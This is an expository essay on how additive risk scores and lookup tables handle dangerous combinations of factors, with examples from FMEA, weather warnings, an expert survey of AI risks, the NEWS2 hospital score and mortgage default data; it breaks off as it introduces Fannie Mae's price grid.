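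Krisper also advises against using two correlated factors, because the second adds little information. This makes sense when both measure the same thing, but dropping one could hide a danger that comes from the two together. If propane and flames often occurred together and the manager stopped rating flames, the boiler room and the garage would look equally likely to explode. Krisper prefers replacing ratings with estimated ranges of probability and loss, and simulating the results. This avoids the arithmetic problems, but Krisper acknowledges that it doesn't easily protect against leaving out an important factor.

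In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers in the car industry list the ways a part could fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They used to multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, but now they use a table instead. Quality Digest (2020) describes two failures that both score 240 under the old method. One can kill a customer, but inspectors catch almost every case (10 × 8 × 3). The other is a minor annoyance that they nearly always miss (3 × 8 × 10). To deal with this, the old method had an override rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its risk priority number.

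In 2019 two trade bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, published a handbook that dropped the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings. In slides on the change, AIAG and VDA (2019) complain that the product weights each rating equally and can't distinguish between combinations that come to 80. There are 21 such combinations, with severities from 1 to 10. The replacement, Action Priority, is a lookup table that assigns each of the 1,000 possible combinations a high, medium or low priority. High priority means that engineers must act to reduce the risk or improve their controls, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*.

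Part of the improvement comes from giving severity the most weight and detection the least. A weighted product could also have separated the two failures that score 240. A table is more flexible, because its designers can make poor detection matter a lot for deadly faults and hardly at all for trivial ones. But engineers still rate each failure separately. If a worn brake and a broken warning light are dangerous only together, someone has to add the pair to the list.

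### A defence and a repair

Talbot accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that most of them apply only when people use a matrix in isolation. He sees a matrix as a way to start a discussion and pick out the most urgent risks, and he thinks managers should look at costs and benefits before they decide what to do. In his example, a matrix rates the risk of someone slipping because of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen as "low", but a plumber costs so little that the rating hardly matters.

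Talbot also wants users to describe each risk precisely, including its source and consequences, which can help with combinations. "Explosion when leaking propane meets a pilot light" is much easier to rate than "leaking propane", which may be harmless or deadly depending on what else is in the room. His defence works well for a meeting where people discuss every hazard, but it is less convincing when a colour triggers action automatically or when there are too many hazards to discuss.

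Risk matrices can cause problems for weather services, which use colours to issue public warnings. Taggart and Wilke (2025) redesigned the matrix for them in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives separate probabilities for moderate, severe and extreme weather, and a category needs at least 10 percent to trigger a warning. A forecast of 9 percent for each category triggers no warning, even though it implies a 27 percent chance of moderate weather or worse. A forecast of 11 percent for moderate weather and zero for the other two categories triggers a yellow warning.

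Taggart and Wilke fix this with overlapping categories. For rain in Sydney, the categories are more than 100, more than 150 and more than 200 millimetres in a day. The forecaster rates the likelihood of each, and the most serious resulting warning applies. The forecast with three 9 percent chances now gets at least a yellow warning, because the lowest category combines all three chances.

The same design can cover several hazards. One of Taggart and Wilke's categories includes large hail, strong wind or both, but it judges the two separately, so it would miss hail that is slightly too small to qualify but does serious damage because a fairly strong wind drives it into windows. For hazards that interact, they suggest using an index on the severity axis, such as Australia's Fire Behaviour Index, which combines the weather with the state of the vegetation.

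### MIT's map of AI risks

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publishes a *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* that places 24 AI risks by their expected severity and their likelihood of significant harm. It draws on a three-round survey of 272 experts from late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). For each risk they knew well, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

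Experts can express more uncertainty by spreading points across severity levels than by giving a single rating, but averaging the levels reduces that spread to one number. The five risks with the highest expected severity all score between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, but their chance of causing a catastrophe ranges from 12.8 percent for false information to 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design. An average of 3 could mean a guaranteed loss of at most $100 million, or a 50 percent chance of a negligible loss and a 50 percent chance of a loss over $100 billion.

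The map is useful for comparing risks one at a time, but it can't show how likely they are to occur together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no extra precautions. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be only 10 percent, but that catastrophe would involve all 18 risks. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this joint probability, but they think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

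Some of the risks also overlap or contribute to each other. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". A third risk, "competitive dynamics", is a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so much of its harm would come through other risks on the map. A single disaster could therefore count toward the ratings of all three.

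The experts also rated each risk on the assumption that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe then fell from about 17 percent to 7 percent for competitive dynamics, and from 21 percent to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. These figures don't show whether slowing the race would, on its own, make an attack less likely. To find out, researchers would need to ask about the two risks together. The 24 risks form 276 pairs, too many for a survey that already asked a lot of its experts, but researchers could start with the pairs that the definitions already connect.

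## Hospital scores: how often combinations matter when outcomes are known

Hospitals are a good place to test points scores, because staff usually find out within days whether a patient got worse. The main score in the UK is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. A nurse can work it out at the bedside without a computer.

Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a nurse takes six measurements and notes whether the patient needs extra oxygen, which makes seven factors. Each measurement gets 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and extra oxygen gets 2. A patient with a total of 5 or more should get an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or a nurse from an acute care team. At 7 or more, the patient should get an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

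An invented patient with a chest infection might score like this:

| Factor | Reading | Points | Readings that get 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | None (yes gets 2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
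| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Newly confused or less responsive |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 | 35.0°C or less |
| **Total** | | **6** | |

None of these readings is alarming alone, but her total is high enough to require an urgent review. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) also requires nurses to check this patient at least once an hour. If she later needs extra oxygen to keep her saturation at 95 percent, her total rises to 8 and her case becomes an emergency.

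Here, adding up points detects a combination that a simpler rule would miss. A patient can total 12 without scoring 3 on any reading, so a hospital that looked only for extreme readings would overlook a very ill patient. The College cites a comparison of the original NEWS with 44 sets of rules based on single extreme readings, covering almost 104,000 admissions. NEWS was good at identifying the patients who got worse, while the other rules triggered many alerts.

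The sum works well because the factors are mostly symptoms of the same underlying problem. The College notes that a serious disturbance in only one measurement is very uncommon, since a fever, for example, usually comes with a faster pulse or faster breathing. Several slightly abnormal readings are therefore several pieces of evidence for one illness, and adding them up is a natural way to weigh them. But a total can easily miss a dangerous combination like propane and a flame. These are separate ingredients of an explosion, and a building manager who finds one learns nothing about whether the other is present.

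Some dangerous combinations of symptoms could still fall below the NEWS2 cut-off. qSOFA, a quick check for sepsis, counts three signs: at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. In a study of patients with suspected infections in 30 emergency departments, 3 percent of those with no signs or one sign died, compared with 24 percent of those with two or more. A patient with 22 breaths a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 100 has two signs but gets only 4 points on NEWS2 if everything else is normal.

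The College thinks such patients are very rare, because something else is nearly always abnormal too. It cites a check of 60 consecutive patients with at least two signs at University College London Hospital, all of whom scored 5 or more. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 1 in 25 patients with at least two signs scored below 5, about 9 percent of samples this size would include no such patient.

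### Where NEWS2 does more than add

NEWS2 has an override rule for extreme readings. Any measurement that scores 3 points calls for an urgent review by a doctor, even if the total is 3, which would otherwise need only a nurse's assessment. The original 2012 version treated a single 3 as seriously as a total of 5. The College lowered the alert level after an analysis of a large set of patient records. Responding to a single 3 as if it were a total of 5 would have increased the workload by 40 percent and detected only 3 percent more bad outcomes.

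A sum could almost replace the 2012 override rule. If every extreme reading got 5 points instead of 3, anyone with one would reach the cut-off of 5, and everyone else's total would stay the same. But the total for a patient with one extreme reading and another reading worth 2 points would rise from 5 to 7, which counts as an emergency.

No other choice of points solves this. Suppose one patient has a single 3, and another has three 2s and a 1 on other measurements, for a total of 7. If one of the 2s and the 1 move from the second patient to the first, the totals become 6 and 4, so the first patient is not an emergency and the second doesn't need an urgent review. This is the same swap as in the four rooms example, with two cut-offs instead of one, so no choice of points can put all four cases on the right side of the cut-offs.

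NEWS2 also has a second oxygen scale, for patients whose lungs have trouble clearing carbon dioxide, usually because of chronic lung disease. Too much oxygen can make carbon dioxide build up dangerously in these patients, so doctors aim for a saturation of 88 to 92 percent. On the ordinary scale, a patient at 90 percent with extra oxygen gets 5 points, enough to trigger an urgent review, even though 90 percent is within the target range. Critics of the original score worried that staff would turn up the oxygen to bring the total down.

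On the second scale, the points for high saturation depend on whether the patient is getting extra oxygen. These figures include the 2 points for the oxygen itself:

| Saturation | Breathing air | With extra oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 0 | 2 |
| 97% | 0 | 5 |

This lookup table includes an interaction between oxygen saturation and extra oxygen. It ranks a saturation of 85 percent as worse than 97 percent for a patient breathing air, but ranks 97 percent as worse for a patient on extra oxygen. Saturation points assigned without regard to extra oxygen could not produce both rankings.

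The College deals with some other interactions by excluding certain patients from the score. It advises against using NEWS2 for pregnant women or anyone under 16, because pregnancy and childhood change how the body responds to illness. It also advises caution when using the score for patients with spinal cord injuries. A clinician who is worried about a patient can call for help whatever the total.

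It is unclear whether the second oxygen scale helps. In *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019) applied both versions of NEWS to records from 251,266 admissions at five UK hospitals. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen case with a bad outcome above a randomly chosen case without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

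Among the 1,394 admissions with documented respiratory failure of this kind, the AUC for death within 24 hours was 0.862 with the old scale and 0.841 with the new one. At the cut-off of 5, the new scale gave fewer false alarms but also flagged fewer of the observations before a death, 81 percent compared with 91 percent for the old scale.

These results don't show whether the change was a mistake. The College added the scale to stop staff from giving too much oxygen, and Pimentel and colleagues couldn't test whether it did, because they calculated the NEWS2 scores from old records. An interaction can lead to better treatment even if it makes a score worse at predicting death.

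### The case for simple sums

Lewis Goldberg also compared his formula for diagnosing psychosis with the judgments of 29 clinicians and trainees, who diagnosed 861 patients from their answers to the MMPI. He reported in 1965 that they were right 62 percent of the time on average, and that the best of them reached 67 percent. His formula was right 70 percent of the time.

Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even the weights in such formulas matter little. The average clinician's judgments of the same patients had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnosis. Formulas with random weights averaged 0.30, as long as each scale counted in the right direction, and equal weights gave 0.34. The best weights still helped a lot, reaching 0.46. Dawes concluded that it was most important to know which factors to include and in which direction each should count.

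Equal weights work when most of the factors carry some information. They did badly in the earlier example because seven of its ten factors were irrelevant to the danger. Goldberg's result shows that clinicians couldn't use patterns to beat a sum, but it doesn't prove that no useful patterns existed.

Computers should be better at finding these combinations, because machine learning methods such as random forests and neural networks can find interactions without anyone specifying them in advance. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compared machine learning with logistic regression in 71 medical studies. Logistic regression normally adds up weighted factors on a logarithmic scale, like the score that gave points for ratios of lung cancer risk.

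In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression on average. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, the average for machine learning could plausibly be from 0.77 to 0.83. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by the equivalent of a rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage in medicine may therefore come from poorly designed comparisons.

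But many of the studies were too small to find interactions. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 factors and 8 bad outcomes per factor. A study with those numbers would have 152 bad outcomes and 171 possible pairs of factors. So Christodoulou and colleagues give a good reason to choose a sum when data are scarce, but only weak evidence that interactions don't exist.

### What interactions add with more data

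The clearest way to measure how much combinations matter is to give two models the same data and let only one use combinations. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) did this in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom about 11 percent died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also used a much larger set of records to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

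The simplest model was logistic regression, which gives each factor one weight. A second model replaced each weight with a curve, so that very low and very high readings could both add risk. NEWS2 has the same structure, since it gives points for a temperature that is too low or too high and adds them to the rest. The third model also included a few pairs of factors, such as age with breathing rate.

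| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmission |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per factor | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| One curve per factor | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Most of the improvement came from the curves. For pneumonia, they raised the AUC by 0.011, while the pairs added 0.003. The model's 46 factors form 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues used just ten, the number that gave the best predictions on patients held back from training.

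When a score assumes that risk changes in a straight line with each reading but the true relationship is curved, a critic might mistake the missing curve for missing interactions between factors. A missing curve is easy to fix, because the designer can change the points for each reading and still add them up.

This experiment didn't test combinations of three or more factors, and results can vary between sets of patients. In a different set of pneumonia records from the 1990s, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. We can't tell from these two figures how much of this large gap came from interactions and how much came from curved effects of single factors.

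Newer warning scores use far more data. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven Health system. In 16,693 of these stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. NEWS, NEWS2 and the older MEWS are points scores, and the other three are proprietary AI models. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose cut-offs that gave each score about the same rate of false alarms as a NEWS total of 7.

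| Score | AUC | Stays with an alert | Stays with an alert and a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 50,512 | 10,924 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 |

The AI model eCART performed best, identifying 1,473 more bad outcomes than NEWS with 4,809 fewer alerts. NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, did better than the Epic Deterioration Index and about as well as the Rothman Index. The authors' affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained US regulatory clearance for eCART, so a comparison by an independent team would be useful.

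eCART can represent interactions, but it also uses dozens of factors that NEWS leaves out. Two of the most important are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure over the previous 24 hours. Edelson and colleagues give both the interactions and the extra factors as likely reasons for its lead, and their study can't separate the two. Pairs of factors added less than 0.004 to the AUC in both of Caruana's tests, so the extra information probably explains most of eCART's lead of 0.064 over NEWS2. On the other hand, eCART had a much better chance of finding interactions than most medical models. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, developed it with records from 901,491 admissions, about 700 times as many as the median study in the 2019 review.

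*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) criticizes NEWS2 for producing too many false alarms and notes that it ignores age, frailty and laboratory tests. This criticism concerns missing factors, which a designer could include while still calculating the score by adding up points.

An older review, *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (2021), shows how easily people can confuse these explanations. In nine studies, machine learning beat points scores on nearly every outcome. But one of the models counted as machine learning was a logistic regression, which can beat a hand-made score just by having better weights.

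### How an average hides a rare combination

An AUC, like a correlation, averages over every patient. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a combination of conditions that is always fatal. That would be about four of the 4,352 patients in Caruana's pneumonia test, and less than 1 percent of the roughly 473 who died.

Imagine that a score misses the combination completely and ranks these four no higher than a typical survivor. Each of them then outranks about half the survivors. A perfect override rule would move all four to the top, where they would outrank every survivor. The gain in AUC is

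(4 ÷ 473) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.004.

The AUC would rise only from 0.854 to 0.858. Someone reading only the averages would hardly notice, even though the second score caught every patient with the combination that the first had missed. This gain is about as large as the gain from the ten pairs in the real experiment. So a small gain could mean that interactions hardly matter for anyone, or that they matter enormously for a few patients.

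The combination's share of the bad outcomes matters more than how rare it is. If only 1 percent of the patients had died, or about 44 people, the same four would make up 9 percent of the deaths. Fixing the score would then raise the AUC by about 0.045, a noticeable amount. A rare combination can thus show up in average accuracy if it causes much of the harm, but not if it adds only a few deaths to a large number of others.

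A hospital might reasonably accept that, since it wants to prevent as many deaths as possible and each one counts equally. This reasoning fails when the rare event is much worse than the common ones. In an AUC, a gas explosion that destroys a building counts as one bad outcome, the same as a burnt hand.

Larger studies can check a specific combination directly. A combination found in one stay in a thousand at the Yale hospitals would occur in about 363 stays, enough to see whether a score usually missed them. But someone has to suspect the combination first and look at those patients separately.

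### Why interactions are hard to estimate

Researchers could instead search the data for interactions, but this often takes a very large sample. The statistician Andrew Gelman explained why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Suppose half of N patients get a treatment, and half of each group are men. The main effect is the average difference that the treatment makes. If σ is the usual spread in patients' outcomes, the standard error of the main effect (its typical error from chance) is

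√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the difference between the treatment's effect in men and its effect in women. Estimating it means comparing four groups of N/4 patients, so its standard error is

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a study needs 4², or 16, times as many patients to estimate the interaction with the same relative precision.

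A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect has only about a 10 percent chance of detecting this interaction. When it finds a statistically significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. So searching small studies for interactions will miss most of the real ones and exaggerate those it finds.

The number 16 depends on the size of the interaction. In a 2023 post explaining the rule, Gelman gives examples with the same main effect of 20:

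| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Interaction | Sample needed, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | The same |

A pure combination danger looks like the last row, because a flame causes no explosions in rooms without propane. If equal numbers of rooms had only propane, only a flame, both, or neither, the interaction would be as easy to estimate as the main effect. Critics are therefore using the wrong number when they cite the factor of 16 to argue that nobody can find combination dangers.

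The bigger problem is that the combination is usually rare. If two unrelated conditions each affect about 3 percent of patients, about one patient in a thousand has both, or 100 in a study of 100,000. Nearly all the uncertainty about the interaction comes from those 100 patients. If outcomes varied as much in every group, an experiment with 1,500 people split evenly among those with neither condition, only the first, only the second, and both would estimate the interaction equally well. An engineer can put propane and flames together in a test chamber as often as necessary, but doctors can't give people dangerous conditions to make the groups equal.

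Searching many combinations also makes false discoveries likely. The 46 factors in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, and a test with the usual 5 percent error rate would flag about 52 of those pairs by chance even if none mattered. The same factors form 15,180 groups of three, which would produce about 759 false alarms. Stricter tests reduce false alarms but also make real interactions harder to detect.

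### Dangers that treatment hides

Even a very large sample may not reveal a danger that doctors already prevent. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were safe to treat at home. One of their models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that this pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment more than made up for the extra danger from asthma.

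If a hospital had used this pattern to decide who could go home, it might have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. Patients with both pneumonia and asthma were in danger without intensive care, but the records contained few who had gone without it. Adding a million more patients who had received the same care would only have strengthened the model's link between asthma and lower risk.

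The researchers rejected their most accurate model, a neural network, because they couldn't tell what other patterns like the one about asthma it had learned. They preferred logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, because a doctor could see the negative weight and change it. The 2015 model with curves and pairs made the same mistake, and a doctor could correct it as easily. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

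## Credit scores and mortgages with several weaknesses at once

Lenders eventually learn how good their predictions were, because each borrower either repays or defaults. They also have records of millions of loans, enough to study many combinations of factors directly. A credit scorecard is a points score that a lender builds from these records.

### How points represent odds

The lender starts by dividing each factor into bands. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 past borrowers repaid and 500 defaulted. One factor might be whether they had missed any payments in the year before they applied:

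| Missed payments | Repaid | Defaulted | Share of all who repaid | Share of all who defaulted | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,600 | 200 | 80% | 40% | 2 | +20 |
| One or more | 1,900 | 300 | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | −32 |

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) describes the standard method. The lender takes the natural logarithm of each ratio to get its weight of evidence, then uses logistic regression to find a multiplier for each factor. If every factor added entirely new evidence, the multipliers would all be close to 1. But people who miss payments also tend to have credit cards near their limits, so a scorecard with both factors needs smaller multipliers to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

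The last step turns the logarithms into points. In this example, missed payments are the only factor, a score of 600 means the average odds of repayment, 19 to 1, and each additional 20 points doubles the odds. A borrower with no missed payments scores 620, or odds of 38 to 1, which matches the 7,600 who repaid and the 200 who didn't. A borrower with a missed payment scores 568, or odds of a little over 6 to 1.

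Since a fixed number of points always doubles the odds, adding points multiplies odds. Suppose that 1 percent of borrowers with no weaknesses default, and that each of three weaknesses triples the odds of default:

| Weaknesses | Points lost | Odds of default | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| One | 32 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| Two | 63 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| Three | 95 | 27 to 99 | 21.4% |

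Someone who added up the extra defaults from each weakness would expect a default rate of 6.8 percent for a loan with all three. The actual rate of 21 percent might look like an interaction that the scorecard had missed, although the scorecard predicts it exactly. As with asbestos and smoking, whether the weaknesses interact depends on whether we add rates or multiply odds. A high joint default rate is evidence that a scorecard has missed an interaction only if it is higher than the rate predicted by multiplying the odds.

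### Risk layering

In 2006, five US agencies warned lenders about risk layering, which means combining several risky features in one loan. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional-Mortgage-Product Risks* gives the example of an interest-only mortgage made without full checks on the borrower's income. With an interest-only mortgage, the borrower repays none of the amount borrowed for the first few years.

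Such weaknesses were common in subprime mortgages, which lenders made to riskier borrowers. In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2007) report that the average subprime borrower in 2006 had a credit score of 618 and owed 86 percent of the home's value. About 38 percent of the loans lacked full documentation.

Under the guidance, lenders were supposed to consider a borrower's risk factors together. If a loan had several risky features, the lender had to show that something else made up for them, such as a higher credit score or a larger deposit. This is similar to adding up points, since strengths offset weaknesses. But the guidance also covered particular combinations. Borrowers with little or no home equity generally shouldn't get loans that let them delay repaying the principal, unless other significant factors reduced the risk. Lenders also had to limit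 risk layering (combining several risky features in one loan) and track the results of specific combinations, such as interest-only loans with a second mortgage on the same home.

Undocumented income is a plausible source of interactions because it makes the debt-to-income ratio less reliable. Suppose a borrower has debt payments of $2,400 a month and claims to earn $6,000. The payments seem to take 40 percent of income, but if the borrower really earns $4,000, they take 60 percent. A ratio of 40 percent is therefore less reassuring when nobody has checked the income, so the points for it should depend on the documentation. An ordinary scorecard can deduct points for missing documents, but it gives the same points for the ratio whether or not the income is documented.

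### Did layered loans do worse than the odds predict?

Davis, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *A Quarter Century of Mortgage Risk*, provide figures that make a rough test possible. They worked out how many of the mortgages made in 2006 and 2007, just before the financial crisis, eventually defaulted. One of their tables covers fixed-rate loans for home purchases that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought or guaranteed. These two government-sponsored companies buy mortgages from lenders. All the borrowers in the table had documented their income, so the third weakness here is heavy debt instead:

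| Loan | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Credit score of 720–769, deposit of at least 40%, debt payments up to 33% of income | 1.1% |
| Same, but credit score of 660–689 | 3.4% |
| Same, but deposit under 5% | 10.9% |
| Same, but debt payments over 50% of income | 2.2% |
| All three weaknesses | 41.1% |

The 41 percent default rate is far higher than any of the three single-weakness rates. The next table compares it with the predictions from three ways of combining those rates. The last column repeats the calculation from a more typical starting point, a deposit of 20 to 25 percent, where the default rate with no weaknesses was 4.2 percent.

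| Method | Prediction from a deposit of at least 40% | Prediction from a deposit of 20–25% |
|---|---|---|
| Add the extra defaults | 14% | 20% |
| Multiply the odds | 44% | 37% |
| Multiply the default rates | 67% | 48% |
| Actual rate | 41% | 41% |

Predictions based on odds come closest from both starting points, one slightly too high and the other slightly too low. Rounding could explain all of the first gap, because a base rate published as 1.1 percent could be anything from 1.05 to 1.15 percent. A scorecard that added points for these three factors would have estimated the risk of the worst loans about right.

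The close match hides some smaller interactions. Among borrowers with better credit scores, heavy debts doubled the odds of default when the deposit was large, but multiplied them by 2.7 when it was tiny. That difference is about 9 points on a scale where 20 points double the odds. This makes sense because a borrower who can't keep up with the payments can usually sell the home and repay the loan, unless the loan is larger than the sale price. A weaker credit score had the opposite pattern, tripling the odds for borrowers with large deposits but multiplying them by only 2.5 for those with tiny ones. The two interactions partly cancel out in loans with all three weaknesses.

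Davis and colleagues used a logistic regression to fill in table cells with fewer than 100 loans, which could make those cells agree with a sum. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac handled so many loans that this probably affected few of the cells used here.

Demyanyk and Van Hemert tested risk layering more directly with a random sample of one million subprime loans from 2001 to 2007. They used a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would be 60 days behind on their payments or worse a year after taking out the loan. They then added the square of each of the four most important factors and the product of each pair. These factors were credit score, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value), interest rate and the later change in house prices.

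The interaction between credit score and loan-to-value was close to zero and not statistically significant. Adding all ten terms barely improved the model's fit. Many of these borrowers had both a low score and a small deposit, so a shortage of cases doesn't explain the result, as it might in a hospital study.

But lenders may have hidden an interaction by choosing their customers carefully. Demyanyk and Van Hemert note that a lender might approve someone with a low score and a small deposit only after learning something reassuring that isn't in the data. These borrowers would then do better than typical applicants with the same weaknesses, much as intensive care made asthma look safe.

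Undocumented income is harder to judge, because this test's four factors didn't include documentation. Davis and colleagues estimated how often each year's loans would default in a repeat of the crisis, first as they were made and then with ordinary features in place of missing documents, unusual repayment terms and lengths over 30 years. For loans made in 2006, the rate fell from 36.3 to 26.6 percent. So these features were dangerous, but the calculation doesn't separate the harm they did alone from the harm in combination with other weaknesses.

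### When house prices fall

A fall in house prices can look like an interaction between weaknesses, because it affects all loans at once. Suppose that falling prices triple everyone's odds of default in the earlier example:

| Weaknesses | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Three | 21.4% | 45.0% |

The gap between the two groups widens from 20 percentage points to 42, although the weaknesses combine in the same way as before. The forecast that 21 percent of the weaker loans would default was too low because it assumed that house prices would not fall, not because it misjudged how the weaknesses combine. The scorecard still ranks the loans correctly, but its points now correspond to the wrong default rates.

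A lender can't spread this risk by making more loans. If 1,000 loans each have a 21.4 percent chance of default and the defaults are independent, the number of defaults will usually be within about 25 of 214. But if house prices fall, the expected number rises to 450.

The pattern of defaults in the crisis fits a shared shock better than an interaction between weaknesses. Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that loans from 2006 and 2007 did unusually badly whether or not the borrower had documented their income, whether the interest rate was fixed or adjustable, and whether the borrower was buying a home or taking cash out of one. Weak growth in house prices explained about 2 to 4 percentage points of the extra late payments one year into these loans. The recorded weaknesses explained little of the change, because they had not become much worse in the average loan.

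Even after Demyanyk and Van Hemert adjusted for house prices and all the recorded factors, the rate of late payments rose with each year's new loans from 2001 to 2007, by 4 to 5 percentage points in total. Rising house prices between 2003 and 2005 had hidden this decline in loan quality. The model's errors also shifted most for loans above 80 percent of the home's value. It overestimated late payments on these loans by 4.6 points in 2001 and underestimated them by 4.2 points in 2007. A scorecard with fixed points for a small deposit would have gone out of date even if no two weaknesses interacted.

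Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that low growth in house prices was especially harmful for borrowers with high loan-to-value ratios, so the shock did interact with one weakness. Suppose two people buy $300,000 homes, one with a loan of $180,000 and the other with a loan of $285,000, and the value of each home then falls by 20 percent, to $240,000. The first borrower can sell, repay the loan and keep $60,000. The second owes $45,000 more than the home is worth, so losing a job could easily lead to default.

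A lender can turn this combination into a single factor by dividing the loan by what the home would be worth after a severe fall in prices. In the example, the ratios are 75 and 119 percent. Davis and colleagues calculated this ratio using the worst likely fall they estimated for each area. In 2006 the national average was above 120 percent. For loans made in 2006 and 2007, the ratio averaged 200 percent in Nevada, where the estimated default rate was 62 percent, and 97 percent in South Dakota, where the estimated default rate was 16 percent. Two borrowers with the same deposit could therefore face very different risks, depending on how far local prices had risen above their usual trend.

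### Separate scorecards for different groups

When one factor changes what the others indicate about risk, a lender can build separate scorecards for borrowers with and without it. For example, one scorecard might cover people with a long credit history and another people with almost none. Each scorecard has its own points for income, debts and other factors, so the same factor can count differently in the two groups.

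This also solves the building manager's problem from earlier sections. In rooms without propane, the only danger is bleach with descaler, which a sum can represent. In rooms with propane, a flame alone is enough for an explosion, and bleach with descaler is still dangerous. A score for these rooms can give 2 points for a flame and 1 each for bleach and descaler, with a cut-off of 2. One split is always enough for four yes/no factors if none of them reduces the danger, because each group then has only three factors left, and a sum can represent every pattern of danger that three such factors can produce.

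Splitting borrowers among separate scorecards leaves fewer loans for building each one. A lender with 2,000 past defaults has an average of 500 for each of four scorecards, and splitting each group in two would halve that. Each scorecard also leaves out interactions between factors within its group unless the lender adds them.

Davis and colleagues had enough data to divide loans much more finely. For each group of lenders and type of purchase or refinancing, they made eight tables, split by documentation, repayment terms and whether the interest rate was fixed. Each table had 320 cells for the combinations of credit score, loan-to-value and debt payments, so the eight tables had 2,560 cells in total. They also tried decision trees, which use patterns in the data to determine how to divide the loans. The trees gave similar default rates with only 250 to 700 cells, so many of the finer divisions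 weren't needed.

### Fannie Mae's price grid

Fannie Mae mixes a lookup table with a sum. It charges lenders a one-off fee on many of the mortgages it buys, as a percentage of the loan. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) first looks up the borrower's credit score against the loan-to-value ratio. This is part of the grid for home purchases with terms longer than 15 years:

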